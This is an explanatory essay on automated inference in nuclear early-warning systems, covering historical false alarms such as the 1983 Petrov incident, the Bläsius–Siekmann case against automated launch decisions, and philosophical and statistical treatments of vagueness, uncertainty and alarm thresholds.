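# Deciding on vague, uncertain and incomplete sensor data in a crisis: the limits of automated inference

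## What a warning system infers, and the argument that it cannot be certain

An early-warning system is a network of sensors, computers and command posts meant to detect a danger early enough for people to act on it. States use these systems to detect nuclear missiles, air-defence crews use smaller ones to detect aircraft, and seismologists use them to send earthquake alerts before the strongest shaking arrives. The sensors measure quantities such as the brightness of an infrared spot or the strength of a radar echo. A person or a program must then infer from those measurements what is happening.

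The inference can go wrong even when every instrument works, because the data may be vague (the categories have no sharp boundary), uncertain (nobody knows which of several well-defined states holds) or incomplete (relevant evidence is missing). In a crisis, the decision cannot wait for better data. Computer scientists worked out early what this means for automation in the case of missile warning. The example is still relevant, as RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, describes artificial intelligence as increasingly part of military sensing, warning and decision support.

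Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to absorb an attack and still destroy the attacker. A government that fears losing this ability may plan to fire its missiles after its sensors detect an attack but before the first warhead lands. Strategists call this launch on warning. Under such a plan, a false inference can start an unintended nuclear war.

### From sensor to decision

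When an intercontinental missile leaves its silo, its engine expels hot gas, and an infrared detector on a satellite measures the brightness of that small patch of the Earth. Software compares the brightness with the usual background of sunlit ground and cloud, and registers a detection if the difference exceeds a threshold. Classification then assigns the event to a category, for instance missile launch, fire or reflected sunlight, based on features such as brightness, duration and movement. The next step is to assess whether there is one missile or several hundred, whether this is a test or an attack, and whether an attack makes sense given other world events. The last step is to choose an action, which may be to wait, raise the alert level or launch.

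Ground radars provide a second kind of evidence by measuring an object's position, speed and direction. Their data arrive later than the satellites' because these radars cannot detect a warhead until it rises above the horizon.

Machines already do much of the early work in warning systems, and hardly anyone proposes changing that. In *KI in militärischen Frühwarnsystemen*, the German computer scientists Karl Hans Bläsius and Jörg Siekmann (2021) argue that people could not classify fast-flying objects or determine their speed, altitude and direction without automatic help. They do not think that either humans or machines are generally better at judging the plausibility of an attack pattern or the state of world politics.

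American records show errors entering at quite different points. Writing in FIfF-Kommunikation's *Wissenschaft für den Frieden* (2023), an issue of a German journal on computing and society, Bläsius and Siekmann summarise a report to the US Senate by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater. It covers the eighteen months from January 1979 to June 1980 and lists 147 signs of a threat that led to the first of three alert levels, or about one every four days. Five alarms led to the second level:

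- In October 1979 a radar that watched for submarine-launched missiles picked up a rocket body in low orbit. The object was real and the classification was wrong.
- In November 1979 a simulation program for testing components was running inside the warning system of NORAD, the North American air defence command, and nobody had told the operators. They saw a massed attack.
- In March 1980 Soviet submarines fired four missiles in an exercise, and one of them seemed to be on a path towards the United States. Here the system had correctly recognised a missile, and the error lay in what people took it to be doing.
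- On 3 June and again on 6 June 1980 a defective chip in a communications unit inserted other values where messages normally carry zeros. The system reported a massed attack although no sensor had measured anything unusual.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) estimate in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that Soviet ground radars gave the leadership up to 15 minutes to decide on a course of action, and that satellites were supposed to extend this to perhaps 30. These figures cover the whole time available for a decision. Bläsius and Siekmann put the time for judging whether an alarm is real at a few minutes, and they expect hypersonic missiles to shorten the time available further.

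### Weighing an alarm

Because the same reading can have several causes, an alarm changes the probability of an attack without settling the matter. Three terms are needed here. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis, such as "an attack is under way", before the present evidence counts. The likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if a given hypothesis were true: a bright infrared signal is very probable if a missile has just taken off, and much less probable, though possible, if none has. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is in. Bayes' rule connects them:

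posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the alarm if there is an attack ÷ probability of the alarm if there is none)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an alarm is 1,000 times as likely during an attack as without one. If the chance of an attack was one in a million before the alarm, it is about one in a thousand after it, and the alarm is almost certainly false. If the officers on duty already put the chance at one in a hundred, the same alarm raises it to about 91 per cent.

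This arithmetic underlies a warning in *Atomkriegsrisiko aus Versehen und Ukraine-Krieg* (Staack, Bläsius and Schwalb, 2022), published four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The paper says that where a government already expects an attack, the assumption that the alarm is real will tend to prevail. The officers may be combining the evidence correctly with a prior that the crisis has pushed too high, and they cannot determine from the sensor data how high it should be.

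Software might one day supply that prior as well. Bläsius and Siekmann describe Preview, a project that the German armed forces began in 2018 to predict crises and wars from internet sources, trade data, intelligence and other data. They know of no link between such programs and nuclear warning, but they worry that officials who meet to assess an alarm could have access to one, and that a forecast of war would then strongly influence how they interpret the alarm.

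A warning system can raise a false alarm, reporting a threat that is not there, or miss a real one. With a given sensor and classification method, lowering the alarm threshold produces fewer misses and more false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. *Wahrscheinlichkeiten dauerhaft größer Null* (Marischka, 2026), a review of Bläsius's latest book, singles out the book's treatment of this trade-off in terms of recall and precision, the vocabulary that computer scientists prefer. Recall is the share of real cases that a classifier finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. Moving the threshold to improve one worsens the other.

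In machine learning, a program fits the classification rule to a large number of examples, so a programmer need not write it. The program then applies the rule to new cases. Somebody still has to decide where to set the rule's threshold.

### The night of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow. When the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites signalled a surprise attack, his centre had to validate the warning before forwarding it to the main command centre. The satellites had joined the command system only that year. In the most detailed reconstruction, Forden and colleagues describe a tense autumn in which the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe and Soviet leaders worried that a coming NATO exercise, Able Archer 83, was cover for an invasion. A few weeks earlier, Soviet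 forces had shot down a Korean airliner.

The satellite on watch was Cosmos 1382, one of nine that took turns observing the American missile fields. An alarm sounded and the system showed one missile launch from the United States, then another, and eventually five.

The warning had passed the prescribed checks, according to *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, an English-language summary from bidt, a Bavarian research institute. Bläsius and Siekmann write that staff had found the satellite to be working correctly. On the explanation most accounts now accept, the staff were right. Their finding was of limited use, though, because checking the instrument can rule out a broken detector but not a bright light from something other than a missile. Bläsius and Siekmann add that, under the regulations, Petrov should at that point have passed the warning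 on.

He judged the alarm false, mainly because he believed that the United States would open a war with a massive strike, not five missiles. According to Physics Today, he also distrusted the satellite technology, and ground radar showed nothing out of the ordinary. According to Bläsius and Siekmann, he also hoped that the alarm was false and did not want to be responsible for millions of deaths, neither of which was evidence that it was false.

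The first of these reasons is an argument about likelihood. If an American attack would almost certainly involve hundreds of missiles, then an attack is unlikely to produce a report of exactly five, whatever the satellite's condition. The argument is good if the assumption about American plans is right, but Petrov could not check that assumption in the bunker. The radar evidence is weaker than it sounds, at least for the first minutes. By Forden and colleagues' figures, radar warning would have come roughly a quarter of an hour after satellite warning, so a real attack would also have left the radar screen empty at first.

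Accounts differ on what he then told his superiors. Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77* says he reported the incident as a false alarm. History Revealed's *The Soviet soldier who saved the world* says he broke protocol by choosing not to report an impending attack, which is compatible with the first account but leaves open whether he reported anything. Forden and colleagues write that he took no action. They also suggest that the system may have sent the warnings to the General Staff automatically, because Petrov later recalled that people there were calling him for more information. If so, senior officers knew of the alarm whatever he decided, and his contribution was to tell them, or let them conclude, that it was not real. The popular picture of one man who alone kept the alarm from the leadership would then be too simple. Accounts also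 differ slightly on the timing. Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, says Petrov began a twelve-hour shift at the Serpukhov-15 centre on the evening of the 26th, which does not fit an alarm just after midnight on that date.

Sunlight probably caused the alarm. Forden and colleagues worked out that a line from Cosmos 1382, then almost 32,000 kilometres up, to Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have continued to the sun at the moment of the alarm. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the background light, but high clouds over Malmstrom would have sat above much of that absorbing air. Near the equinox, with the satellite, the missile field and the sun in line, these clouds could have reflected concentrated sunlight into the infrared sensors. Further "launches" would have appeared as different clouds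 caught the light.

The three call this a guess, but note in support that the Soviet Union apparently began keeping a backup satellite in geostationary orbit the next year, so that it could see the American fields from two very different angles, at least one of them free of reflections. Later accounts are firmer, and according to a summary of press reports carried by the National Security Archive, an investigation traced the alarm to sunlight reflected off the tops of clouds. The geometry and the later design change both fit that finding.

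If the explanation holds, the measurement was accurate and the detection correct, because there really was an unusually bright infrared source. The mistake was in classifying that source, and Petrov caught it at the next step by asking whether the reported attack made sense. His superiors first praised him and then interrogated him, and he received a reprimand for errors in his logbook. Forden and colleagues report that he thought the investigators wanted a scapegoat for hardware that had gone into service too early.

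### The argument of Bläsius and Siekmann

Bläsius, who taught computer science at the Trier University of Applied Sciences, has worked on early warning since 1983. Siekmann is a founder of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. Their joint work on the subject goes back to *Computergestützte Frühwarn- und Entscheidungssysteme* (Bläsius and Siekmann 1987), a paper in the journal Informatik-Spektrum. They returned to it in several articles and in a chapter for *Künstliche Intelligenz und nukleare Bedrohungen* (Bläsius, Schwalb and Staack 2022), a volume on the risk of accidental nuclear war. Across these texts, their argument has four premises and a conclusion.

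1. **The data behind an alarm are vague, uncertain and incomplete.** Brightness and size vary continuously, and neither has an obvious point at which a signal becomes a missile's signal. Light from the sun or moon and flocks of birds have caused errors. Some signals may never arrive, since a steerable missile can evade detection and an attacker can jam the sensors, so nobody can count on several independent sources to confirm an attack. Knowledge of the political situation would help in reading an alarm, but it has the same defects.

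2. **No procedure draws guaranteed conclusions from such data.** If Anna is a child of Ben and Ben is a child of Clara, then Anna is Clara's grandchild, and no further fact can upset this. Rules about sensor signals have exceptions. AI research offers ways of working with such rules: a program can attach probabilities to its statements, or it can assume the typical case (birds fly) and withdraw the conclusion when it meets a contradiction (this bird is an ostrich). Either way the conclusion may be false. Bläsius and Siekmann add that, so long as no inconsistency turns up, a program cannot determine automatically that its conclusion is wrong.

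3. **In a crisis nobody has time to check the output.** Automatic recognition often draws on hundreds of features, and the systems usually cannot give a simple reason for a result. Even if a system listed the features that it had used, people could not verify them in a few minutes. What remains for them is to believe the machine.

4. **Nobody can test the whole system in reality.** Engineers can simulate a massed nuclear attack but cannot observe how sensors, software and staff would perform together in a real one. Other technologies became safe through trial and error, with losses that stayed within limits. A mistaken nuclear strike allows no second attempt.

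The conclusion is that the decision to launch must not be left to a machine.

These premises need different kinds of support. The first is partly conceptual, because it needs definitions of the three defects, and partly factual, because it needs evidence of how far a particular warning system's data suffer from them. The second is conceptual. It concerns what follows from what, so no better sensor or larger computer could refute it, though one may ask how much depends on the word "guaranteed". The third is factual and depends on how many minutes there are, what the screens show and what the staff have learned to do. The fourth is also factual, and it concerns the complete system in real use, not single components, which engineers can and do test.

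None of the four premises contains a "must", so the conclusion needs a further premise about values. Bläsius and Siekmann state that the survival of humanity must not depend on the decision of a single person or a machine. The mention of a person matters because vague, uncertain and incomplete data are no better for a human judge. They concede this, and compare Petrov with the crew in Iran that shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020. The United States had killed the Iranian general Soleimani, Iran had fired on American positions in Iraq, and the crew, expecting an American attack, mistook the airliner for a cruise missile. They suggest that a machine using the size of the radar signal and the civil flight plans might have done better, but that a machine in Petrov's place in 1983 might have judged the reported attack to be real.

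The 2021 article therefore goes beyond a ban on automatic launch. It rejects launch on warning altogether, whether humans, machines or both decide, and denies that AI can fix it. Their 2023 article in FIfF-Kommunikation makes a narrower demand, that no decision to use nuclear weapons be automatic. It also calls for arms agreements and a better exchange of warning information between the nuclear powers. The two positions are compatible, but a person can oppose automatic decisions without rejecting launch on warning.

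The latest statement of the argument is Bläsius's book *Künstliche Intelligenz und Krieg*, which appeared in February 2026 with a foreword by Siekmann. It places the warning in the wider context of autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and an AI arms race. Bläsius expects automatic decisions to dominate at every level of warfare, and people to become less and less able to assess or correct them. He does not oppose AI in general. Marischka notes his hopes for self-driving cars and his view that autonomous weapons could be built to hit more accurately and cause less collateral damage.

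Bläsius also writes in the book that an event is certain to happen eventually if its probability stays permanently above zero. This is true of a constant risk. At one per cent a year, the chance of at least one such event is about 39 per cent over fifty years and 63 per cent over a hundred, and it approaches certainty over longer periods. But the claim can fail if the risk keeps falling. If the risk starts at one per cent a year and halves every year, it never reaches zero, yet the chance of the event ever happening is less than two per cent. Bläsius expects the present course of confrontation and rearmament to increase the risk.

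## Vagueness: when a category has no sharp boundary

In their first premise, Bläsius and Siekmann describe the data behind an alarm as vague and give brightness as an example. Strictly, the vague part is a category that people apply to the measured brightness, such as "bright" or "bright enough to be a rocket plume", because it has no sharp boundary. The brightness itself is a quantity that a good detector can measure to several decimal places.

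A vague category has absolute borderline cases, which no possible method of inquiry could settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a boy whom people cannot classify as obese or not obese by looking at him. His mother can calculate his body mass index and, if that leaves a doubt, try other tests. He is an absolute borderline case only if no possible test could settle the question. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described such cases in 1902 and attributed them to indeterminate habits of language, not to the listener's ignorance. A sunlit cloud that looks like a rocket plume in one satellite's data does not show vagueness, because data from a second satellite at another angle may distinguish the two.

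Vague categories also seem to tolerate small changes. If one man is tall, a man one millimetre shorter seems to be tall too. Philosophers call this property tolerance, and it leads to a paradox.

### The sorites argument

The paradox takes its name from *soros*, the Greek word for a heap. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains do not make one either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), such an argument needs a series of values along a dimension that decides whether the category applies. Neighbouring values must differ only slightly, and the category must be true of the first value and false of the last. Infrared brightness will do. Suppose, on an invented scale, that a large rocket's plume measures 250 units and ordinary sunlit ground 50:

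- A source of 250 units is bright enough to be a rocket plume.
- If a source of 250 units is bright enough, so is a source of 249 units.
- If a source of 249 units is bright enough, so is a source of 248 units.
- The same holds for each further step, down to: if a source of 51 units is bright enough, so is a source of 50 units.
- Therefore a source of 50 units is bright enough to be a rocket plume.

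The opening premise is true by assumption. The 200 conditional premises look almost as certain, because one unit seems too small a difference to separate a plausible plume from an implausible one. The argument uses only one rule of logic, which lets anyone who accepts A and "if A then B" infer B. Yet the conclusion is absurd, and a system built on it would raise the alarm over every patch of sunlit ground. Someone who starts at 50 units and works upwards can just as easily "prove" that no source is bright enough.

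The natural response is to reject the general claim that a drop of one unit never matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a good independent reason to do so, taken from the logician George Boolos: the claim also implies that if 250 units are enough, so are 50. In classical logic, however, rejecting the claim means accepting that the series contains two neighbouring readings, perhaps 163 and 162, of which one is bright enough and the other is not. Hardly anyone believes that "bright enough" has such a sharp boundary. The category "at least 150 units" avoids this problem because the premise "if 150 is in the category, so is 149" is plainly false.

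In practice, "bright enough to be a rocket plume" has to mean something like "bright enough to take seriously", which is vague. Finding the dimmest plume would not give a usable threshold, because how bright a plume appears depends on the engine, the altitude, the cloud cover and the viewing angle, and a small rocket under thick cloud can be almost invisible. Whether a rocket caused the signal is a different question, which normally has a definite answer even if nobody in the command post knows it.

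Categories of judgement are harder to replace with a factual question. Suppose officers must decide whether an attack is "imminent", and they know the adversary's plan down to the minute of launch. An attack one minute away is imminent. If an attack *n* minutes away is imminent, so is one *n* + 1 minutes away. Repeating this step 525,599 times leads to the conclusion that an attack a year away is imminent. The officers have all the information about the attack, but they still cannot say where imminence begins. Even after an attack, they could disagree about whether it had been imminent a week earlier.

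"Hostile act" is vague in more than one way. A fighter that flies straight at a warship with its weapons radar switched on may commit a hostile act at a distance of one kilometre. Ten metres more can hardly matter, but by that reasoning, repeated 49,900 times, the same flight would be hostile at 500 kilometres. Speed, radar mode, radio silence and the preceding week's events also count, and two competent officers may weigh them differently. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes this as multidimensional vagueness, in which speakers leave open which features count, how to combine them and where to set the threshold.

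### Ambiguity, generality and measurement error

In ordinary speech, people also call a word "vague" when it is ambiguous or general. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, a founding paper of the modern debate, separates the three using invented definitions of "nice" for numbers. If the word means only that numbers greater than 15 are nice and numbers less than 13 are not, it is vague, because its meaning leaves 13, 14 and 15 open. If it has two complete definitions, "greater than 15" and "greater than 14", it is ambiguous. If its only definition is "greater than 15", it is general, since it covers infinitely many numbers, but perfectly precise.

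A speaker can remove an ambiguity by saying which meaning they intended. A watch officer who reports "contact" can explain that she meant an object on the radar screen, not a radio exchange. She cannot remove the vagueness of "imminent" in the same way. If she announces that she will use it to mean "within ten minutes", she gives the word a new meaning for a special purpose. The distinction between ambiguity and vagueness is not entirely settled, because some theorists treat vagueness as a kind of ambiguity among many closely related precise meanings.

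Engineers also use "vague" and "fuzzy" differently from philosophers. Smets (1999), in *Theories of Uncertainty*, reports a usage in which "at 4 or 5 p.m." is vague and "at about 5 p.m." is fuzzy. In that usage, fuzziness is the absence of a sharp boundary, which philosophers call vagueness.

Measurement error is easy to confuse with vagueness because both make people reluctant to answer yes or no. Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, separates them by imagining a person who can see only that a glass is between 60 and 70 per cent full. If asked whether the glass is at least 65 per cent full, she should say "I don't know", and a closer look would give her the answer. If asked whether it is "pretty full", she would mislead by saying "I don't know", because that would suggest she could not see the glass well. "It's around two-thirds full" would be a better reply. Similarly, replacing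 an infrared detector that has an error of ten units with a more accurate one can settle whether a source exceeds 150 units, but not whether 150 units counts as bright.

### Three accounts of a borderline reading

Suppose a detector measures a source at exactly 150 units, halfway between clearly dim and clearly bright. Philosophers disagree about whether "this source is bright" is then true.

Epistemicists hold that, in a borderline case, the proposition a vague sentence expresses is either true or false, but we cannot know which (Williamson, 1997, *Précis of "Vagueness"*). On this view, the way speakers use the word "bright" fixes a sharp boundary, so one of the 200 conditional premises is false. Suppose that a source of 150 units is bright and one of 149 is not. An officer who calls the 150-unit source bright is right, but only by luck, because she would have said the same of the 149-unit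 source and been wrong. She therefore does not know that the 150-unit source is bright. To know that a source is bright, she needs a margin for error, meaning that slightly dimmer sources must be bright too.

This account keeps classical logic, and Williamson counts that logic's simplicity and past success as reasons for accepting the account. But a sharp boundary is hard to believe in, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even proponents grant that the view is intuitively implausible. Some function of everything that speakers are disposed to say would have to put the boundary at 150 rather than 151, and nobody could recognise that function if they found it.

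In his 1975 account, called supervaluationism, Fine treats vagueness as a deficiency of meaning that speakers could repair in many ways. Suppose that every threshold between 100 and 200 units is an admissible way of making "bright" precise. A statement is true if it is true on all of these thresholds, and false if it is false on all of them. A source of 210 units is then bright and one of 90 is not. For a source of 150 units, "this source is bright" is neither true nor false, because it is true on some thresholds and false on others. "This source is either bright or not bright" is still true, because it holds on every threshold, and "if the source of 150 units is bright, so is one of 160" is true for the same reason.

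In the sorites argument, each admissible threshold makes exactly one conditional premise false, but a different one each time, so no single premise is false outright. The general claim that one unit never matters is false, because it fails on every threshold. Supervaluationists therefore accept that there is a cut-off but deny that it is true of any particular value that it is the cut-off. Critics object that an existence claim should have at least one true instance.

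A third group holds that truth comes in degrees. Much of the technical apparatus comes from Zadeh (1965), in *Fuzzy Sets*, where the electrical engineer Lotfi Zadeh defined a set whose members belong to it to a grade between 0 and 1. A membership function assigns the grade. For "bright" it might be:

- membership = 0, if the brightness is 100 units or less
- membership = (brightness − 100) ÷ 100, if the brightness is between 100 and 200 units
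- membership = 1, if the brightness is 200 units or more

A source of 120 units is then bright to degree 0.2, one of 150 units to degree 0.5 and one of 180 units to degree 0.8. On one standard rule, from the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, a conditional is fully true unless its second part is less true than its first, in which case its degree of truth is 1 minus the difference. Each one-unit step down from 200 to 100 lowers the membership by 0.01, so each of those conditionals is true to degree 0.99. This explains why every premise looks acceptable, even though a hundred steps lower the membership from 1 to 0.

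Under Zadeh's rules for combining grades, the grade of "not bright" is 1 minus the grade of "bright", and the grade of "A and B" is the lower of the grades of A and B. Fine thinks that no rule of this kind can be right. He considers a patch of colour on the border between pink and red. "It is pink and it is red" is false, since nothing can be both, but if the patch is also borderline small, "it is pink and it is small" is indefinite. A rule that uses only the grades has to treat the two statements alike. With the brightness function above, "the source is bright and not bright" gets a grade of 0.5, when it ought to get 0. Software that combines vague features by Zadeh's rules will give a contradiction the same score as an ordinary borderline description.

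Zadeh described a membership function for "much greater than 1", with a grade of 0.2 at 10 and 0.95 at 100, as precise but subjective. The same is true of the points 100 and 200 in the brightness function and of the supervaluationist's range of admissible thresholds. It is also unclear where the borderline region itself begins. Philosophers call this problem higher-order vagueness, and adding grades does not obviously remove it. The philosopher Mark Sainsbury complained that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". A possible reply is that polygons with more and more sides approximate a circle ever better without being one, and for engineering a useful approximation may be enough.

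### Membership of 0.5 and probability of 0.5

According to Smets, a grade of membership expresses how strongly a well-known state of the world belongs to an ill-defined set. Zadeh insisted that fuzzy sets are "completely nonstatistical in nature". A grade of 0.5 therefore does not mean an even chance, although the two would look identical on a screen.

If a detector measures a source at exactly 150 units and its membership in "bright" is 0.5, a second exact measurement will give 150 again and the grade will stay at 0.5. In another case, a transmission fault has destroyed the reading, and the operators know only that it was either 90 or 210 units, with equal probability. The probability that the source is bright is also 0.5, but a second reading is worth waiting for because it will move that probability to 0 or 1. It would also settle a bet that the source is bright, whereas the same bet on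 the source measured at exactly 150 units would have no agreed winner.

Bets of this kind give probabilities an operational meaning. Smets notes that the membership grades in fuzzy set theory have no equally accepted meaning. He adds that their exact values hardly matter if a program only takes maxima and minima, because the conclusions then depend only on the order of the grades. The values do matter when the program adds or multiplies grades, and combining grades with probabilities raises further problems.

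Probability can still describe vagueness, provided it is clear what the probability is about. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a model in which the threshold for a word such as "tall" varies at random. If speakers' thresholds for "bright" are spread evenly between 100 and 200 units, half of all speakers will call a source of 150 units bright, and 80 per cent will call a source of 180 units bright. The proportion of speakers who call a source bright is then exactly the membership function above. The 0.5 is a real probability that a randomly chosen speaker would call the 150-unit source bright, but it carries no information about whether a missile has taken off.

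### Whether vagueness is only ignorance

If Williamson is right, a sceptic could argue that vagueness is ordinary ignorance rather than a separate defect, because the source is either bright or not and the officer does not know which.

Most people would resist this. *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* (Wright, 1994) describes the usual view that the indeterminacy at the edge of a vague concept is real, like the edge of a blurred shadow. Dorr replies that ignorance explains why people decline to say whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy, but not why they decline to say whether a two-thirds-full glass is "pretty full". Even someone who knew all the relevant facts about the glass would not want to answer yes or no.

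Dorr acknowledges that anyone who accepts both vagueness and the reply must give up the common assumption that borderline matters are unknowable. Suppose that nobody can know that a borderline source is bright, and that nobody is ignorant of its being bright either. Being ignorant of a fact means that the fact holds and one does not know it. If the source were bright, everyone would be ignorant of its being bright, so it is not bright. The same reasoning about "not bright" shows that it is bright, which is a contradiction. In a later handout, *Williamson on Epistemicism*, Dorr (2005) observes that Williamson assumes we lack knowledge and does not consider rejecting that assumption.

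Wright makes a different objection to epistemicism in a chapter also titled *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*. He argues that Williamson at best explains why nobody can locate the cut-off, which leaves the rest of the borderline region unexplained. He also defines a borderline case as one in which two people can give conflicting verdicts without either being at fault. This definition suits practical work better than the idea of a hidden boundary.

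The outcome of this argument makes little difference to a warning system. Williamson himself says that we cannot know the truth in a borderline case, so even on his view, no satellite or radar will reveal whether 150 units counts as bright. Even if we call this ignorance, it differs in practice from ignorance of the brightness itself, which a better detector would remove.

The sceptic is right, though, that people can give up too early. Detectives once could not decide some murder cases because the suspect had an identical twin, until they learned that twins have different fingerprints. A designer who calls the distinction between plume and cloud vague may likewise stop looking for the measurement that would separate them.

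### Thresholds and labels as choices

Software that must either raise an alarm or stay silent needs a sharp rule, so somebody has to turn "bright" into something like "at least 150 units". According to Fine, a linguistic decision can close the gaps in a vague word's meaning. That decision is constrained, since a threshold of 20 units would count bare ground as bright and one of 900 would exclude every plume on the scale. But within the borderline region, no reading shows that 150 is correct and 140 is not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness, people judge a sharpened definition by its simplicity, its usefulness and how much ordinary usage it preserves, not by whether it is true.

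The choice of threshold still affects how many sources are reported. Suppose that a satellite records 60 sources spread evenly between 100 and 200 units. A threshold of 120 classifies 48 of them as bright, while a threshold of 180 classifies only 12, so the same measurements can produce four times as many reports. The designer can use records of past launches to count the plumes and clouds above each threshold, but must also judge how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, which depends on how much harm each error would do. An operator who sees the label "bright source" may not realise that somebody chose the threshold behind it. The encyclopedia describes a similar misunderstanding, in which a speaker settles a riddle by quietly redefining a word and the audience may think that he is merely applying what everyone already knew.

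Zadeh suggested a more cautious rule with two thresholds. If a grade of at least 0.8 counts as belonging to the set and a grade of at most 0.2 as not belonging, then sources of 180 units or more are bright, those of 120 or less are not, and the rest are indeterminate. The operator can at least see which cases are borderline. But the designer now has to choose two thresholds instead of one, as well as the membership function.

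Machine learning does not remove vagueness, even though nobody writes the rule. In supervised learning, people still label the examples. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that the trained model gives a new case a score for each category and converts the scores into probabilities. Vagueness remains when two categories score almost equally, or when even the highest score is very low. With only two categories, someone must still choose the threshold, and according to the encyclopedia that choice depends partly on utility.

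Labelling the data involves further choices. Suppose three analysts label recorded signals as "bright" or "not bright", one drawing the line at 120 units, another at 150 and the third at 180. By Wright's definition, none of them need be mistaken. If their team goes with the majority, every signal above 150 units is labelled "bright", and a model trained on these labels will learn a boundary near 150. The final labels will not show that the analysts disagreed about every signal between 120 and 180. The boundary would instead be at 120 if one vote were enough, and at 180 if all three analysts had to agree.

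The team could instead keep all three labels for each signal. A well-fitted model would then give a signal of 160 units a score of about 0.67, since two of the three analysts call such signals bright. This preserves the disagreement, but an operator could easily mistake the score for a two-thirds chance of a missile. Having the same analysts label ten thousand more signals would only show more precisely where each of them draws the line.

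Real analysts are less consistent than these three. People disagree with one another about whether an elevator is a vehicle, and also contradict their own earlier answers, according to research that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites. The philosopher Diana Raffman has suggested that when people working step by step through a series switch to the opposite verdict, they also become inclined to reclassify the last few cases before the switch. If that is right, an analyst's label for a borderline signal depends partly on which signals she saw just before it.

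The effect on a given model depends on how many of its training cases are borderline and what the labels describe. If analysts disagree about whether a past signal came from a missile, the team may be able to use launch records to find out who was wrong and correct the label. No such record exists for "hostile act" or "imminent attack". Ordinary testing will not reveal the problem if the same analysts label the test cases by the same vote. A model with a boundary at 150 units could then score 100 per cent. If the team had instead decided that a single vote was enough, a model with a boundary at 120 could also score 100 per cent.

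## Uncertainty: when the possible states are clear but the true one is unknown

Uncertainty in the narrow sense means knowing all the possible states but not which one is true. For example, an officer looking at an infrared signal may know that it came from a launch, a fire, reflected sunlight or an equipment fault, but not which. There is a definite answer to whether a missile caused the signal, even if there may be none to whether the signal counts as "bright".

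Uncertainty differs from imprecision. In an example from Smets, someone who is sure that John has at least two children is imprecise but certain, while someone who thinks John has three children but is not sure is precise but uncertain. A radar operator may likewise be certain that there are between 3 and 7 objects, or report exactly 5 with some doubt. People can often become more certain by being less precise. But a report can be precise, confident and false, as when the Soviet system showed five missiles in September 1983 and there were none.

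### Chance and lack of knowledge

An infrared detector gives slightly different readings of the same source because of random electrical noise, so even an engineer who knows the detector thoroughly cannot predict the next reading exactly. When a launch alarm sounds, a missile either has or has not left its silo, but the officer does not know which. Smets calls the first kind of uncertainty objective, because it belongs to the set-up that produces the event, and the second subjective. He adds that some theorists, including the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, deny that objective probabilities exist.

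It is hard to separate a real probability from one that only reflects ignorance. The American economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, imagines two men in front of an urn. One knows only that it holds red and black balls. The other knows that there are three red balls for every black one. For the first man the chance of drawing red is one half, and for the second it is three quarters. A determinist can say that both figures reflect ignorance. The first man does not know the proportions, and the second does not know the position of every ball and the movement of the hand, which would tell him the colour in advance. Knight was not satisfied with this argument. He thought that people trust the odds on a coin because they know that nothing favours heads, not merely because they know of nothing that does.

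If sunlit clouds caused the false alarm of 1983, anyone who had worked out the positions of the satellite and the sun beforehand could have predicted that false alarms were much more likely than usual that night. Without that knowledge, the risk of a false alarm would have seemed the same as on any other night. A false-alarm rate may therefore be an average over conditions that a better-informed person would treat separately.

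### Knight's risk and uncertainty

Knight distinguished three ways of arriving at a probability. With a perfect die, anyone can calculate that the chance of a six is one in six without throwing it. An insurer can't calculate a building's chance of burning down this way, but can count fires among similar buildings. A manufacturer considering a larger factory can do neither, because there are too few similar cases to count. He has to estimate the probability, and may also estimate how likely that estimate is to be right.

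Knight proposed the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and kept "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. The definition above is broader and covers both the die and the factory, so calling his second kind "unmeasurable uncertainty" helps avoid confusion.

Knight did not think the boundary was sharp. Insurers never find perfectly similar buildings, and probably no decision is entirely without precedent. Statistics can also mislead when they combine unlike cases. Knight mentions that American soldiers in the Philippines had a lower death rate than the general population of the United States. This did not show that the Philippines were healthier, because the general population included the old and the sick. Similarly, a false-alarm rate based on a whole year of satellite data may be wrong for a night near the equinox.

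A warning system involves both of Knight's kinds of uncertainty. Its operators can count false alarms, as in the American record of 147 threat signs in eighteen months, but there have been no nuclear missile attacks to count.

### How false alarms and misses trade off

A designer who wants to miss fewer launches must accept more false alarms, and how many more depends on how much the readings from missiles overlap with those from the background.

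In an invented example, sunlit ground and cloud give readings that average 80 units, and rocket plumes give readings that average 200. Each set of readings follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 units, so about two thirds of the readings lie within 20 units of their average. The system raises an alarm if a reading is above a threshold.

| Threshold | Launches missed | False alarms when there is no launch |
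|---|---|---|
| 140 units | 1 in 740 | 1 in 740 |
| 154 units | 1 in 93 | 1 in 9,300 |
| 170 units | 1 in 15 | 1 in 294,000 |

Raising the threshold from 154 to 170 units makes false alarms about 32 times rarer, but the system misses six times as many launches. Only a better detector improves both figures. If the standard deviation fell to 15 units, a threshold of 140 would produce about one miss in 32,000 launches and one false alarm in 32,000 checks.

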